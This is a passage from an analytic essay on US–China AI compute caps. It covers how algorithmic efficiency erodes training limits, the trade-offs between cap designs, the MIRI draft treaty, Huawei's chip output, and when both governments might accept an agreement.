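Rising efficiency makes a fixed limit easier for the trailing side to accept. Its models would keep improving after it signed, and its engineers could still overtake the leader by finding better methods. In the acceptance condition, V(c), the value of its position under the cap, is therefore higher than an estimate based on hardware alone. But D, the value of reducing the shared danger, is lower because the cap only delays dangerous models, so a government that cared mainly about the danger would have less reason to sign.

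Efficiency gains give the leader more to worry about. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes two ways they undermine a limit on training. Developers may become able to build a dangerous model legally, below the limit, or to build one on a cluster too small for inspectors to watch. Suppose a model needs 10^26 FLOP on the day of signing, and each chip runs at 40 percent of its peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. A secret run of 100 days would then need about 29,000 chips. Two years later it would need about 3,200 if efficiency tripled each year, and about 290 if efficiency rose tenfold each year. Washington already struggles to count China's smuggled chips, and a few hundred would be very hard to find.

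Inspectors could not directly measure how much algorithmic progress had loosened the cap either. They can count chips, but a better algorithm may be a few lines of code known only to its inventors. The table shows how uncertain the limit would become, based on Epoch AI's range of estimates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^26 FLOP run is worth after two years | Limit needed after two years to keep models at the same level |
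|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | 10^28 | 10^24 |
| 50-fold | 2.5 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^22 |

Negotiators who agreed on a cap of 10^26 could not predict to within a factor of 600 what it would permit two years later. Beijing and Washington could both sign because they expected different rates of algorithmic progress, but one of them would then have a reason to leave once the real rate became clear.

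### Lowering the limit and restricting research

The obvious remedy is to lower the limit as efficiency rises. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let the parties adjust its limits after signing, and Barnett thinks they would have to. If they lowered the limit exactly as fast as algorithms improved, the best legal model would stay at the same level, creating the kind of performance ceiling that Pilz and colleagues describe. The leader's new models would stop improving, and the trailing side would need fewer chips each year to match them.

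However, the two countries would have to agree on whose algorithmic progress determines how far the limit falls. Suppose American developers become ten times as efficient in a year and keep their methods secret, while Chinese developers become three times as efficient. A tenfold cut in the limit would keep American models at the same capability, but the largest legal Chinese training run would be only 30 percent as effective as the year before. A threefold cut would keep Chinese models at the same capability and let American ones keep improving. To choose fairly, each government would need to know how efficient the other's laboratories were, which those laboratories would regard as a valuable secret.

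Each cut would also restrict newcomers more than the leader, which could keep using its older models. India objected to a similar feature of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The other remedy is to slow progress in algorithms. Barnett argues that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI more capable and leave narrower work alone. To check compliance, inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance the most capable models, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret programme unnoticed.

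Barnett admits this would be hard to verify. Researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and governments might not open their classified programmes even if they had nothing to hide. Once AI systems can do the research, watching human researchers will achieve much less. Interviews would also raise M, the harm a state expects from what inspectors learn, because researchers who can explain what they are not working on can usually reveal what they know. The United States would probably have more of that knowledge to lose.

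A research ban would remove much of what makes a fixed cap tolerable to China. China could no longer make up for missing chips with better methods, and with its hardware frozen too, it could not catch up at all. The United States would make a real concession by giving up the chance to extend its lead through research, but China would have great difficulty confirming that American laboratories had stopped.

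## Can a cap be designed to let the trailing side catch up?

Negotiators could stop the leader first, or slow it more, and let its rival keep building for a while, whereas a freeze stops both countries on the same day. There are several ways to let the rival catch up, which differ in how soon they would restrain AI, how much the leader would give up and how much each side would have to show inspectors.

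### The same race under different limits

Suppose again that a leader has 100 units of compute and doubles its stock every year, while a trailing side has 10 units and triples its stock every year. Under a common ceiling of 400 units, the leader has to stop growing after two years, when the trailing side has 90. The trailing side keeps growing and catches up during the fourth year. If its stock grows only 1.5-fold a year, it catches up about nine years from the start.

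The table compares this ceiling with other designs. The ratio limit uses the naval proportion of five to three. The growth limits let the leader add 10 percent a year and the trailing side 65 percent. The stocks after four years are calculated on the assumption that the trailing side can triple its stock each year.

| Design | Leader after four years | Trailing side after four years | Years until equal, if trailing side can triple yearly | Years until equal, if it can grow 1.5 times yearly |
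|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1,600 | 810 | 5.7 | Never |
| Freeze | 100 | 10 | Never | Never |
| Ratio limit of 400 and 240 | 400 | 240 | Never | Never |
| Common ceiling of 400 | 400 | 400 | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Common ceiling of 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| Growth limits of 10% and 65% | 146 | 74 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| Ceiling of 5, below both sides | 5 | 5 | At once | At once |

The limits let the trailing side's compute grow by a factor of 1.65 a year and the leader's by 1.10, so the trailing side gains on the leader by a factor of 3/2 each year. It catches up as fast as it would in an open race, but after four years the two countries have 220 units in total instead of 2,410. If both governments expect the trailing side to triple its compute yearly without an agreement, neither gives up any relative position by accepting the limits.

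If each side values the reduced danger at 5 percentage points, both would accept a deal that gives the trailing side between 29 and 39 percent of the leader's stock in year three. The growth limits give it 34 percent. The trailing side would refuse a freeze, which gives it 10 percent, and the leader would refuse the naval ratio, which gives the trailing side 60 percent, and the ceiling of 400, which gives it about 68. Both would also accept a ratio fixed at 35 percent in year three, but by year six the trailing side would have expected to be ahead, so it would want to leave.

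The growth limits work only if the two governments share that forecast. A leader that expects its rival to grow 1.5-fold a year would refuse the deal, because it expects to be 24 times as large as its rival in year three without a deal and only four times as large with one.

Growth limits also need inspectors from the first day, because nobody can check a 65 percent increase without knowing the starting number. China would have some reason to declare its smuggled chips, even though Washington would learn from the count, because every chip it hid would reduce its allowance. A high common ceiling would suit a secretive country better, because inspections could start later. If outside estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, a country that seems to have 10 units has at most 20, and even if it tripled that every year, it would take more than two and a half years to reach a ceiling of 400.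 The delay might make a cap more acceptable to Beijing, which has refused nuclear limits that left it plenty of room, perhaps partly because of the inspections.

A cap set below both sides' current levels makes them equal immediately, as Japan's proposal for a common upper limit would have done in the 1930s. The leader would have to scrap 95 units and the trailing side 5. It is hard to imagine American companies destroying nearly all their chips, but a limit on training runs can be set below what both sides do now without anyone scrapping hardware.

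### What room to grow costs in safety

A ceiling of 400 changes nothing for the first two years, because the leader quadruples its stock as it would have done anyway. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, its 400 units will then do the work of 3,600 of today's. A government that expects dangerous systems within those two years would get no protection from the agreement.

A ceiling of 100 avoids the delay, but the leader would have to stop expanding on the day of signing, with data centres half built. Negotiators could also combine a high ceiling on stocks of chips with a low limit on individual training runs. The trailing side could then add chips for its hospitals and businesses while neither side trained larger models.

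Governments might also treat the ceiling as a target. At Vladivostok in 1974, the United States accepted a limit well above the forces it planned to have. A trailing government might subsidise chips it had no immediate use for, in case a later agreement lowered the ceiling before it could build up to it. But even if both sides built to the limit, there would be far less compute than in an open race. Together they would hold 800 units, as many as the leader alone would have in year three without an agreement.

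### A ban on large training runs

The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute thinks AI far smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like present methods.

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s, each running at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, would need about five years to reach the banned level. An earlier version, which Scher described in a talk in August 2025, set the limit at eight chips.

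The United States and China would be the first members of the council running the agreement, and each could use its own intelligence services to check the other's compliance. The restrictions would last until researchers had a record of solving the problem of controlling advanced AI, which might take decades.

This cap would limit training runs to less compute than either side already uses. DeepSeek's V4 took roughly ten times the limit. China's shortage of chips would hardly matter for training, since a thousand chips running at the same rate could complete the largest legal run in about a month.

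The draft acknowledges that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". It accepts that loss because it considers even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable. It also estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In the acceptance condition, the draft relies on a very large D, the value of reducing a shared danger. It says that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree.

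The American concession may be smaller than suggested. American companies would keep their better models and their larger stock of chips for running them, while the limits on training and research would stop Chinese companies from catching up. Officials in Beijing could reasonably see this as another cap that freezes China's disadvantage.

The authors might reply that today's models are not the danger, so it hardly matters who has the best ones. But they also write that once someone has trained a system that can automate much of AI development, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research suggests that such a system may be close. American companies could reduce the unfairness by giving China copies of their existing models, though Washington would then be deliberately strengthening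 a rival.

### Limits on new data centres

Albert Wenger, the investor who writes the blog Continuations, proposes a much simpler limit, on new data-centre gigawatts. He would check it with methods borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation system. Governments would declare their largest sites, account for chips and memory, and admit inspectors. He points out that gigawatt data centres are easier to find than uranium enrichment plants, because satellites can detect them and their heat.

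Wenger also thinks a slowdown would have economic benefits. Companies are years away from using everything current models can do, so AI developers could let their revenue catch up with their spending. China would gain time to build up demand at home and rely less on exports. He expects share prices to fall, but prefers that to a larger crash later.

He gives no figures and does not say how the two countries would divide the allowance. Suppose each could add 10 gigawatts a year, starting from the 56 and 24 gigawatts that Everlyn and colleagues estimate for the end of 2026. After five years the United States would have 106 gigawatts and China 74, so China would rise from 43 to 70 percent of the American total. If a Chinese gigawatt delivered only half as much computing as an American one, China would rise from 21 to 35 percent of the American total.

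Wenger would let other nations build more to serve their own populations. He doesn't extend this to China, although it has far less compute per person than the United States. If China could add 20 gigawatts for every 10 the United States added, the two would have equal power capacity in just over three years.

A limit on large sites would miss small ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend that inspectors track chips from the factory instead of looking for data centres. A cluster of 5,000 H100 chips draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A government could link 20 such clusters for one large training run, and could afford to do so even if spreading the work out raised the cost by 30 percent. Together, the clusters would draw only about 120 megawatts. Wenger's limit might not stop a secret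 run of that size, but it would slow an industry that is building gigawatts of capacity.

### Slowing only the leader

Scher and Thiergart also imagine an agreement that restrains mainly the United States. In their story, an American company working with the government builds a system that can do almost any job that can be done remotely. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. Beijing fears that the Americans will use the system to develop a far more capable one, and threatens war if they continue.

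To avoid that war, the two governments agree to let China check that American AI development is moving slowly. Most of the monitoring takes place in the United States, because China has too little compute to need much monitoring. China might also receive the previous generation of American models, or some of the money the United States earns from AI. Scher and Thiergart present the story as plausible but do not predict it.

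Such a deal would suit China very well, because the United States would slow down while China would hardly have to open its own data centres to inspection. The United States would gain mainly by avoiding a war, so the deal depends on whether Washington believes the threat. Washington would have reason to doubt it, because by Powell's reasoning a war between nuclear powers is too destructive to be worth starting.

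The leader would also have to slow down first, with no assurance that its rival would ever do the same. Gan shows that if the leader moves more slowly than the follower's own research, the follower will overtake it unless the leader finishes first. A milder slowdown keeps the leader in front but leaves it less time to respond later. *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle 2026) argues, however, that people who expect pacing to let China win the race misjudge what Beijing can do.

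Who is right depends on how long the restraint lasts and what it covers. If the leader stopped at 100 units for 18 months, the trailing side would end with 52 units on the fast path and 18 on the slow one, so the leader would still be well ahead in compute. Its lead in models would disappear sooner, because an eight-month lead would last only 16 months if American developers worked at half speed. A one-way agreement would therefore probably have to be short, or become mutual before the lead ran out.

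Equality might not be stable, either. Gan argues that an agreement between equals holds only if a country that secretly broke it would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. If a lead of a few weeks were enough, both sides would be safer with strict inspections in place before the gap closed.

### The Montreal Protocol's grace period

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Developing countries could delay each step by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person each year and stayed under that level during the delay. Developed countries ended almost all CFC production and use by 1996. Developing countries froze theirs in 1999, halved it by 2005 and had to end it by 2010.

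The interim limit is the most useful part for a compute cap, and the Kyoto Protocol had nothing like it. Suppose the leader stops at 100 units immediately and the trailing side gets a four-year grace period. Without an interim limit, the trailing side could finish with between 51 units on the slow path and 810 on the fast one. With a limit of 60 units during those years, it would finish with between 51 and 60. An American president could then tell the Senate what range the country was agreeing to. Before signing, Beijing would want to know what limit would apply in year five, because a rule that held it at 60 while the leader stayed at 100 would turn the grace period into a ratio limit.

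The protocol also gave countries reasons to join. Richer members set up a fund in 1990 to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals, and China joined the protocol the following year. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

But chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and nothing replaces compute in the same way. The sums were also much smaller. Scher estimated that the CFC market had been worth around $10 billion at the time, while Nvidia's shares were worth $4 trillion when Scher wrote. Comparing a market with a company's total value exaggerates the difference, but AI is clearly the larger industry by far.

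Cheating was also easier to detect, because air samples can reveal CFC emissions but not a hidden training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China.

### Can chips or models buy China's consent?

Room to grow under a cap helps a country much less if it can't get the chips to use that room. In December 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited public estimates that American firms would produce at least 20 times as many chips as Chinese firms that year, adjusted for performance, and at least 50 times as many in 2026. These figures measure production, and American firms sell much of their output abroad, but they make the slow path look more likely for China if it has to rely on its own factories.

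A ceiling would still help a country on that path, because it stops the leader's stock from growing. After four years the trailing side would have about 51 units with or without the deal, but that would be 13 percent of the leader's stock under a ceiling of 400 and 3 percent in an open race. If the leader also sold the trailing side 40 units a year, the trailing side would reach the ceiling in under seven years instead of nine.

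Several proposals would reward countries with chips for joining. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would not export large quantities of the best chips to any country that failed to meet international safeguards. *Sharing the AI Windfall* summarises Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, in which a coalition probably led by the United States would share the benefits of AI with countries that regulated it. Both plans could give China chips that the United States now withholds, but neither promises it equality.

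AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* openly aims to prevent equality. Washington would export chips that match the best China makes itself, and would try to hold the American advantage in compute at a fixed, favourable level. AI Frontiers estimates that advantage at between nine and twelve to one. Washington alone would set this ratio limit, and Beijing would have no reason to give anything in return for it.

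*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposed far more generous compensation for the trailing side. It starts from the premise that both countries would lose too many civilian benefits by giving up advanced AI, which isn't true of giving up missiles. But a model is software, so the leader can give its rival a copy and keep its own.

The rival might suspect the copy was an inferior version. Goldstein and Salib would therefore merge a leading laboratory from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a joint one called "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI money into it to keep it the best in the world. Each country would adapt the shared model to its own politics and values, and they would split the compute for running models roughly equally.

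The equal split would be the leader's biggest sacrifice. If all compute counted and the two sides had 100 units and 10, the leader would have to hand over 45. If only the laboratory's own chips counted, American companies would keep most of their advantage. Either country could also build something better in secret, so the plan would need much the same inspections as a cap. The plan would not limit AI, though Goldstein and Salib expect a joint laboratory to be more careful than two racing ones. By October 2026 they had turned from this offer to the threat of throttling.

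Thorbecke (2026) objects to any such bargain in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. She wants the two governments to keep AI safety talks separate from trade, because "existential risks can't become bargaining chips", and would settle for each side understanding the other's fears and how it is addressing them. This may well be the best way to start a dialogue. But a cap requires much more than a dialogue does, and negotiators who could not discuss export controls would have little to offer Beijing in return for accepting one.

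Chips are also an uncertain incentive to accept a cap. The November rules on chips rented abroad give Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026). Promised access could therefore depend on one official's judgement.

Beijing may not want the chips anyway. McGuire warned that the H200 sales Trump had approved would triple the computing power China added in a year, according to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*. Yet Chinese companies held off on completing the purchases, on guidance from Beijing. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not moving in mid-September 2026. Conditions on both sides had slowed the sales, so the delay does not prove that China would refuse chips as part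 of a treaty. But China is trying to build its own chip industry, so it has reason not to let its companies depend on a rival's chips.

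## Do China's own chips change who would accept a cap?

Beijing has turned down much of the computing power it could buy today, apparently so that Chinese companies will make their own chips later. If that works, a cap would lock in a smaller disadvantage for China, and the United States would have a smaller lead to protect. The plan depends on a handful of factories, which so far can't keep up with demand.

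### What Huawei can make

By Epoch AI's median estimate, Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. In computing power, Huawei's 2026 output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which began shipping in 2022, and Nvidia's output would equal 23 million.

The main bottleneck for China's own chips is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks before American export controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips made in 2026 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, which makes them suitable for processing a user's input but worse at generating the answer.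 The rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

The processors are a second problem. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy the most advanced chip-printing machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei compensates by using more silicon per chip and linking thousands of chips together. But larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a defect, and larger systems lose more time moving data. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

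In September Huawei moved the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward to the first quarter of 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026), three quarters earlier than planned (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). But it also cut the number of Ascend 960 chips in its largest single system from 15,488 to 4,096. 何 reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, admitted the company could not meet even Chinese demand. An earlier launch won't help much if the factories can't make more chips.

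Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. But its software is much less mature than Nvidia's, which makes the chips hard to use. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese laboratories now use domestic chips more, according to Epoch AI, but they still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

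### The chips that stayed in Hong Kong

By early November, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 does about as much computation as an H100, so together these chips had roughly two-thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei would make in 2026. Chinese companies wanted the H200s badly, and a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier.

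For a time the two governments' rules contradicted each other. Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only overseas, while Washington required Chinese buyers to use them only in China, according to FT中文网's *Huawei's AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*. Beijing later let in small numbers, and in July officials reportedly told companies they could buy some H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should favour Chinese chips for running their models. On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

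In December 2025, McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that China's earlier refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. That was a reasonable guess at the time, but Washington then approved the H200, which has six times the H20's processing power, and Beijing held most of those back too. It may have been waiting for an even better chip, but more likely it wanted to guarantee Huawei's sales, even if Chinese laboratories had to go without those chips for a few years. A government that makes that choice is probably thinking more about the 2030s than about 2027, and that would greatly affect how it judges a cap.

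### A widening gap, or enough for one laboratory?

McGuire forecast that Huawei would fall further behind. Even if it made chips much faster than most analysts expected, its output would drop from 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. This fast scenario assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and Epoch AI now thinks it did make 800,000. His main scenario therefore underestimated Huawei's output, but his conclusion has held up because Nvidia's output has grown even faster.

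Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) uses the forecast to argue for tighter controls. It gives the same figures, 4 and 2 percent, so it probably isn't independent evidence. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, thinks Washington could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI models by 2028 if it stopped smuggling, overseas rentals and large-scale distillation.

Beijing's import policy fits CSIS's view that one well-supplied laboratory matters more than the national total of chips. If Beijing admitted 200,000 H200s for training, they would fill two clusters as big as the largest CSIS described, and Huawei would keep the much bigger market for running models. Huawei's output for 2026 could fill about nine such clusters. But CSIS expects this approach to fail by 2030, when training a single leading model may take millions of chips.

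Both views could be right for the next few years, because they apply to different kinds of cap. China might already be close enough to the United States to use most of its allowance under a limit on training runs, but its national stock of chips is far smaller and probably falling further behind. Beijing could therefore reasonably accept a cap on training runs and reject a freeze on chip stocks, or the reverse, depending on how it expects its chip industry to grow.

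### What each side should prefer

The acceptance condition supports only part of the common expectation that, as China approaches parity, a mutual cap will disadvantage Beijing less and Washington more.

Suppose again that each percentage point of the American stock is worth one unit to both sides, and that each side values the reduced danger at 5 units. If both expect that, without a deal, China will have 25 percent of the American total in three years, Beijing should accept any share of at least 20 percent and Washington any share up to 30 percent. The table applies this rule to three situations: a widening gap, slow catch-up and near parity. Near parity has two rows because it matters whether China is still gaining. "Equal limits" means a common ceiling that both countries can reach.

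| Situation | China's share today | Share both expect in three years | Shares both would accept | Freeze at today's share | Equal limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widening gap | 14% | 5% | 0–10% | Only Beijing accepts | Only Beijing accepts |
| Slow catch-up | 14% | 25% | 20–30% | Only Washington accepts | Only Beijing accepts |
| Near parity, levelling off | 92% | 96% | 91–101% | Both accept | Both accept |
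| Near parity, China still gaining | 92% | 120% | 115–125% | Only Washington accepts | Only Washington accepts |

Beijing loses 11 points from a freeze during the slow catch-up, but only 4 near parity if growth levels off. The half of the expectation that says a freeze hurts China less near parity is therefore right only on that condition. If China is still gaining quickly as it draws level, it loses 28 points, more than at any earlier stage.

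Washington has less to lose from a cap as China's own chips close the gap. Under equal limits, the United States would lose 95 points when the gap is widening, 75 during a slow catch-up and 4 near parity. The loss is small near parity because Chinese factories have already removed most of the US lead, leaving little for a treaty to take away. Officials who compare a treaty with the lead they used to have will still find it painful, and the Trump administration's stated aim of dominance encourages that comparison.

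The arithmetic gives every point the same value. If a slightly larger stock would let one country build a decisive system first, the last few points before parity could be worth more than all the others together. Both countries might then race hardest when they were nearly equal.

### Does history support this?

The Soviet Union refused a freeze while it was behind and accepted one after catching up. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on long-range bombers and missiles. The United States then had several times as many land-based missiles as the Soviet Union, which rejected the proposal and kept building. By November 1969, when the talks that produced SALT I began, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, and in 1972 it agreed to freeze its launchers.

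This is good evidence that a trailing state becomes readier to sign as it catches up, but other things had changed besides parity. The same package limited missile defences, where Moscow feared American technology. Reconnaissance satellites could also now count missile silos without inspectors on the ground. And Moscow could have gone on adding launchers faster than Washington, so under the simple condition it would have refused again. Instead, Moscow gave up some of that growth to restrain the Americans elsewhere.

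China signed the 1996 test ban after apparently finishing the tests it needed, although it was still far from parity. That suggests Beijing might also accept a compute cap well short of parity if it ever decided it had enough, but "enough" is harder to define for compute.

In other cases, growing strength has not made a state more willing to accept limits. Japan left the naval treaty when it thought it could do better without one, and China has hardly softened its refusal to limit its warhead stockpile, which has tripled since 2020. A rising state that expects better terms in three years loses little by waiting, unless it thinks something terrible may happen in the meantime.

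The leader has the opposite incentive. If Washington believed that China would move from the slow catch-up to near parity and keep gaining, it should try to settle early, because the smallest share Beijing would accept rises from 20 percent in the second row of the table to 115 percent in the last. Johnson's proposal was an early offer, but it offered Moscow only permanent inferiority. An offer that let China reach 25 percent would have a better chance.

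Hardly anyone in Washington is proposing a compute cap. Anthropic writes that the prospects for productive engagement are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", and McGuire would also widen the lead before bargaining. But Anthropic's paper also warns that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. If so, the danger that an agreement could reduce is greatest when the two countries are level, which is also when they have the most reason to sign one. Anthropic could reply that China would have less reason to listen by then. In his newsletter *ChinAI*, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University isn't convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer (*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*).

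### What self-sufficiency does to the bargaining

A country that can't make many chips gives up very little by promising to limit them. If each side agreed to add no more than the equivalent of 2 million H100s a year, nearly all the restraint would fall on the United States, because Huawei, using only Chinese memory, would still be below that limit in 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China expands its memory production enormously and Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million. The same limit would then cut China's output by more than four-fifths, a real concession that an American president could show the Senate.

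The president would have less to offer in return, because access to American chips is worth little to a country that makes its own. The threat to cut off those chips, which Goldstein and Salib's "throttling" depends on, would also be weaker. Washington could probably still offer chipmaking machines. SMIC would benefit from better ones for years to come, and they need spare parts and servicing, which Washington and its allies could withhold if China broke the agreement.

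Export controls may be speeding up China's independence in chips. Nvidia, which wanted to sell chips to China, warned the Trump administration that Huawei's production and sales "will soar" if Nvidia stayed shut out, according to The Wire China. Ding has also raised this risk. Anthropic answers that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the controls and still can't make advanced chips in quantity. The disagreement is largely about timing. Controls on memory and machinery are clearly holding Huawei back now, while controls on finished chips give it customers whose money will pay for later factories.

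Chips made in China are also harder for outsiders to count. Analysts now rely on Taiwanese customs data, purchases of foreign memory and the monthly revenue of two distributors suspected of smuggling. Those clues disappear when a chip's silicon, memory and packaging all come from China. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of what Epoch AI now thinks Huawei alone produced. CSIS expects China to hide its production capacity and the share of its chips that work, and thinks the United States might not learn of major advances for one or two years.

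A treaty could send inspectors to the factories, and a self-sufficient China would have less reason to keep them out, because Washington could no longer use their chip count to cut off foreign parts. So M, the harm a state expects from what inspectors learn, should fall for Beijing as Washington's need for inspectors rises. Some proposals would have chips monitor their own use, but Huawei would have to cooperate for its chips to do this, and ChinAI points out that tighter controls make that less likely.

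### When both might sign

Each government now seems to believe the forecast that gives it a reason to refuse a cap. Treasury Secretary Bessent thinks China is many years behind in chips, while Chinese commentators say their country is catching up. Suppose Washington expects China to have 5 percent as much compute as the United States in three years, and Beijing expects 25 percent. If each side would concede 5 percentage points to reduce the danger, Washington would accept a Chinese share of at most 10 percent and Beijing would accept no less than 20, so they could not agree on a cap.

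They may disagree partly because they are looking at different years. If Huawei goes from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2028 to between 12 and 18 million in 2030, it will grow by a factor of about 3.5 to 4.2 a year, somewhat faster than the world's compute has grown recently. The gap would widen until about 2028 and might then start to narrow. A freeze that ended in 2028 would not hurt Beijing, and could even help it, provided it could keep building factories, but a freeze through the 2030s could deprive it of its best chance of catching up.

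The expected arrival date of very powerful AI therefore matters to both sides. Anthropic expects it by 2028. If that is right, most of the contest will take place while the gap is widening. Beijing should then want a freeze now, and Washington has little reason to agree to one except fear of the technology. Ding objects in ChinAI that people have been predicting such systems "two years away" for most of a decade, and that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to change the balance of power. If Ding is right, China has time to build its industry and strong reason to wait. Progress since that exchange in May, including METR's finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, supports Anthropic's view of how fast capabilities will improve. It is weaker evidence about how quickly armies and economies will put them to use.

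There is probably a period when Washington and Beijing would both accept a cap because of their relative positions alone, but it hasn't started. It would begin when Washington could see its lead shrinking and end when Beijing became confident of overtaking. Under Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, it would probably start around the end of this decade at the earliest. The agreement would have to let China's compute grow faster than that of the United States, because Beijing would still be too far behind to accept a freeze. If Chinese memory makers expand more slowly, the period will start later or never. Washington could also miss it if it had no reliable count of Chinese chips and went on believing that the gap was widening.

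Shared fear of losing control of AI could make a deal possible sooner, whatever happens to Chinese chip production. In the example of conflicting forecasts, neither government would have to change its forecast. A deal becomes possible once each side values the reduced danger at 10 points instead of 5, because both would then accept a Chinese share of 15 percent. At 11 points, both would accept even a freeze at today's 14 percent.

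Both governments would have to fear the technology more than they fear each other, though. If only American officials were afraid, Washington would accept a larger Chinese share, but Beijing would still hold out for 20 percent or more. Anthropic reports that more researchers in Chinese laboratories now worry about safety, yet only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. A serious accident could change this quickly, particularly one in China. But an accident at an American laboratory might also persuade Beijing that it should not be the only country without such a system, and so to build faster.
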